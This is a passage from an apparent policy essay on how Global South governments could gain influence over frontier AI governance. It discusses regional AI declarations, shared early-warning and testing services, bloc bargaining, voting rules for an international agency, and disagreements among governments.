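Larger totals can mislead too. The UN's 4,200 participants average about 25 per state, but many came from companies, universities and campaign groups, and the average doesn't show how many people Malawi could afford to send. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members have nearly half the world's population. The members' populations add up to about 40% of the world total, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that share.

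A better measure of influence would track what happens to countries' requests. A researcher could list what the African Union asked for before a meeting, find which requests appeared in the final text, and check two years later whether any developer had acted on them. Okolo and Raji call for clear metrics of inclusion and regular reviews, but they do not score influence this way in their paper.

### What regional groups asked for

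At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. It came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund to build infrastructure and support new companies. The fund, still a proposal when Okolo and Raji wrote, would equal about 9% of what five American companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The African Union has also obtained a G20 seat and agreed on its own non-binding AI strategy.

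Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration in October 2023. It emphasises human rights, regional needs and the preservation of indigenous knowledge, and led to a working group on an intergovernmental AI council for the region. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary AI guide for governments and businesses in February 2024. It includes risk-assessment templates that companies can use directly, which makes it more practical than most such documents.

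These texts mainly guide the regions' own governments and businesses. The Group of 77 has asked more of the outside world, especially technology and help in using it, and has obtained a UN forum where it can continue to make these requests. Civil society groups from the same regions have made different demands. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions called for a "Global South-led AI paradigm" based on human rights and respect for environmental limits.

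None of these groups appears to have obtained advance notice of a release or a right to see a developer's test results.

### What could countries get by acting together?

A shared early-warning service would require the least from developers. Before releasing a model that could find flaws in banking software, a developer would tell selected national cybersecurity agencies what the model can do and what to repair first. The burden on the company would be small, and the warning might help it avoid blame after an attack. If the company is American, its government would benefit too, because American banks have branches and customers abroad.

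Leaks are the main weakness of an early-warning service for 150 governments, and whoever ran it would have to assume they would happen. Microsoft gives trusted security companies early details of flaws in its products. In 2025, it stopped sending sample attack code to some Chinese members of that programme, after investigating whether a leak had helped hackers. A service for governments could still send a warning that is safe to publish, such as a list of old systems to replace within 60 days. Even that would have helped a central bank that could not tell in December 2026 which cryptography to worry about.

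Pooled testing would let several countries share the cost of a laboratory. If 20 governments together matched the American testing centre's annual budget of $10 million, each would pay $500,000 a year, slightly less than Chile's AI centre spent on Latam-GPT. Countries with a common language could also use the same tests. A good Hausa test serves Niger as well as Nigeria, and a Swahili test serves both Kenya and Tanzania.

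Developers might welcome one competent tester instead of 20 separate requests, especially if it gave them expert test questions they lacked. The American government would be harder to persuade, at least about unreleased models, because it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from Britain. The laboratory could avoid this problem by starting with open-weight models and those already on sale, which it could test without special permission. It would then find faults after release, when developers can still correct them but users have already encountered them.

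A non-aligned group on digital matters would go further and bargain as a bloc. Like the Cold War movement it is named after, whose members joined neither side, it would try to avoid depending on either Washington or Beijing. In the earlier example, a developer earns $5 a year from each user and spends $20 million a year to comply with a country's rules. Twenty countries with a million users each would bring in $100 million a year. If each had its own rules, the developer would spend $400 million on compliance and leave. With one common set of rules, it would spend little more than $20 million and have a good reason to stay.

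So the group would get more from identical rules than from joint speeches, and developers would have a commercial reason to accept them. But each member could gain by leaving. A developer could offer one government a data centre or free subscriptions for its schools in return for looser rules, and the others would have less to bargain with. The American government could also retaliate. Canada, a G7 member, cancelled a tax on large technology companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Most countries in such a group would find American pressure harder to resist than Canada did.

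Guaranteed AI access in return for safety rules resembles the bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. But countries that export nuclear technology later set their own export rules in a separate group that most treaty members do not belong to. A guarantee of AI access could fail in the same way, because an American export order would override a company's promise.

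It is also unclear what most countries could offer. Kenya would give up nothing by promising not to train a dangerous frontier model. A more useful promise would be to secure the models it receives, prosecute people who resell access, and report incidents to the developer. In return, it might ask for 90 days' notice before its access is cut off, except in an emergency. A developer could accept that, since it wants reliable customers. The US government has less reason to accept, because it has already cut off access once and a notice period would make doing so less effective. The exception for emergencies might also cover every case that matters.

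The easier terms for WAICO members in China's draft export controls are a preference rather than a guarantee, because China can change them.

An international agency with inspectors could in principle delay a release, but only if the United States and China made its decisions binding on their own developers. Voting would be an early obstacle. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy, and the American share is large enough to block major decisions. If an AI agency allocated votes by ownership of computing power, the United States would have at least 71% from the chips of five American companies alone. With one vote per country, it would have about 0.5%, which it would not accept. Developing countries would hardly accept votes based on computing power. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*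 notes that they campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s.

A double majority might work better. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, can require a decision to have the support of 60% of its participants and of the donors who gave 60% of its contributions. In an AI agency, this rule would let the Global South block a decision, but not force a delay that the United States opposed.

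The two governments' best reason to join would be to check on each other, but they can do that without 190 other countries. By July they were preparing bilateral talks on AI, according to The Next Web. Developers might prefer one agency to dozens of national regulators, but probably not one that could stop a product for months. Of the five proposals, this one would give the Global South the most power but is the least likely to be adopted soon.

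### Do more participants make decisions too slow?

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the UN panel and dialogue, but the dialogue first met almost 22 months later. By contrast, the American government stopped access to Fable 5 three days after its release. If a model were helping attackers break into hospitals, waiting for the General Assembly to act would take too long.

According to Forethought's comparison of voting rules, unanimous decisions are slower than majority votes, but states are more willing to join a body when others cannot outvote them, and they comply more with what they have agreed. A country that had no part in making a rule therefore has less reason to enforce it.

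How much compliance abroad matters depends on the rule. An American developer can test its model properly whether or not Ghana complies. But a ban on reselling access to a model works only if the countries where resellers operate enforce it, and police investigating an AI-assisted theft may need records from a server in another country. Compliance abroad will matter more as dangerous abilities reach open-weight models that anyone can host.

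Governments can also apply rules quickly even if they took a long time to agree on them. Under the International Health Regulations, which 196 parties have accepted, the head of the World Health Organization can declare an emergency after consulting a small committee. An AI agreement could similarly let a few experts order a pause under conditions that many countries had agreed in advance. Informing more governments takes almost no extra time. The American government could send the Kenyan and British governments the same warning, worded so that it is safe to make public, on the same afternoon.

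### Governments with different interests

Governments in the Global South can all call for a fairer system and still disagree about what to ask for, because their interests differ. India has a huge market, its own developers and direct access to officials in Washington, so it may get more by negotiating alone than in a group. Malaysia earns money from data centres and needs American chips. Small, poor countries with little computing capacity may care most about cheap access.

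These countries' governments also differ in how far their citizens can trust them with AI. WAICO's members include Brazil, whose courts and data protection authority have restrained technology companies, and Myanmar, whose army seized power in 2021. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software could also help security services break into a journalist's phone. Mexican authorities bought the spyware Pegasus to fight crime, and researchers later found traces of it on the phones of journalists and human rights lawyers. Rich countries' agencies can abuse such tools too, and some already have access to them.

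This is a strong argument against giving every government the most capable cyber models. It is a weak argument against telling them what to repair, because a warning that a payment system is vulnerable is much less useful to a secret police force than a tool that breaks into phones. Before anything more sensitive than a warning is shared, someone would have to judge which agencies are trustworthy. If a developer or the American government makes that judgement alone, access again depends on their approval. A panel drawn from several regions could instead set public conditions, such as requiring a court's permission for surveillance and an outside audit of how the agency uses the model. Some governments in the Global South would fail to meet those conditions and would probably vote against them.
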